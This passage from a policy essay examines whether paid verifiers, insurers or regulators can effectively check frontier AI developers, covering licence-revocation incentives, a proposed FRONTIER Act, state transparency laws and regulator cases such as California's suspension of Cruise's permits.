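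Supporters reply that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but this gives the verifier a financial reason to be strict only if revocation is likely enough. Suppose a verifier earns $50 million a year, including $10 million from one developer. If a strict report brings a 30% chance of losing that client, it costs the verifier an average of $3 million in annual fees. If a lenient report brings a 1% chance of losing the licence, it costs an average of only $500,000. The strict report would be the better financial choice only if the chance of losing the licence exceeded 6%.

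The FRONTIER Act is meant to raise that chance. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the changes it recommended. Verifiers would also have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. These rules are useful, but the government may not discover a bad assessment until after an accident. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that an earlier draft would have shielded verifiers from liability. They would then have had less to lose from a wrong assessment.

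Weil doubts that licensing can work, because a government able to check the verifiers' work would hardly need them. This is a little overstated, since checking a sample of assessments takes fewer experts than doing them all. But with only a handful of leading developers, the difference in the number of experts needed would be small.

A certifier's reputation is another possible safeguard, because nobody will value the certificate of a firm known to be lax. *Intermediaries Revisited* finds that practice falls well short of this theory, and that even the most established certifiers have faced allegations of laxity and self-dealing. UL seems to have stayed reliable although manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil attributes this to customers, who want safe products because a faulty lamp would hurt them. AI customers have less reason to insist on safety when the danger is mainly to others.

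The simplest improvement would be for a regulator to assign the auditor and bill the developer. The developer then couldn't shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. Weil would rather have an insurer hire the evaluator, because the insurer pays if the evaluation is wrong. His proposal is stronger for losses the insurer can cover. For larger losses, he acknowledges that the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and he also wants public oversight.

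### Are regulators the real gatekeepers?

Much of the control that private companies seem to have may come from public regulators. California's DMV ended Cruise's driverless service in the state by suspending its permits, and no insurer or customer could have restored them. When Paccar, a private company, refused to remove observers from Aurora's trucks, Aurora bought other trucks and continued its deployment.

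The DMV had little money at stake, which suggests that a party can block a deployment without meeting the test's condition about losses. Such officials may be too cautious or too lenient without losing money from the mistake. They can also lack information, as the DMV did while it waited for the full video of the Cruise crash.

Governments often act through private companies. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes how regulators make firms reserve a contractual right to inspect other companies and act on any violations. If a state required AI developers to carry insurance, an insurer that refused to cover a developer would be using power the state had given it. But private refusals don't always depend on regulation. For example, GXO could have rejected Digit after its pilot even if no agency had taken a position on the robot.

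US regulators still have limited powers of their own over advanced AI. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish information about how they manage risk and to report serious incidents. DLA Piper (2026) sees an emerging national standard for transparency in these state laws, but these requirements do not make developers get permission to release a model. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a White House framework for government tests up to 30 days before a model's release, which developers can decline.

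The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. It would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers in areas such as auditing, so Illinois could lose its audits before they begin. Developers would find the emergency power much harder to avoid than an insurer's refusal, but it would work only if officials learned of the danger in time. Officials also could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

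The accord lets us compare the two explanations. If auditors object to a model in 2027 and its developer delays it without a law or official forcing the delay, private oversight has some power of its own. If developers overrule their auditors until a regulator can order them to stop, the power to block models really lies with the regulator. Outsiders will be able to tell which is the case only if the companies disclose the auditors' objections as well as the audits they passed.
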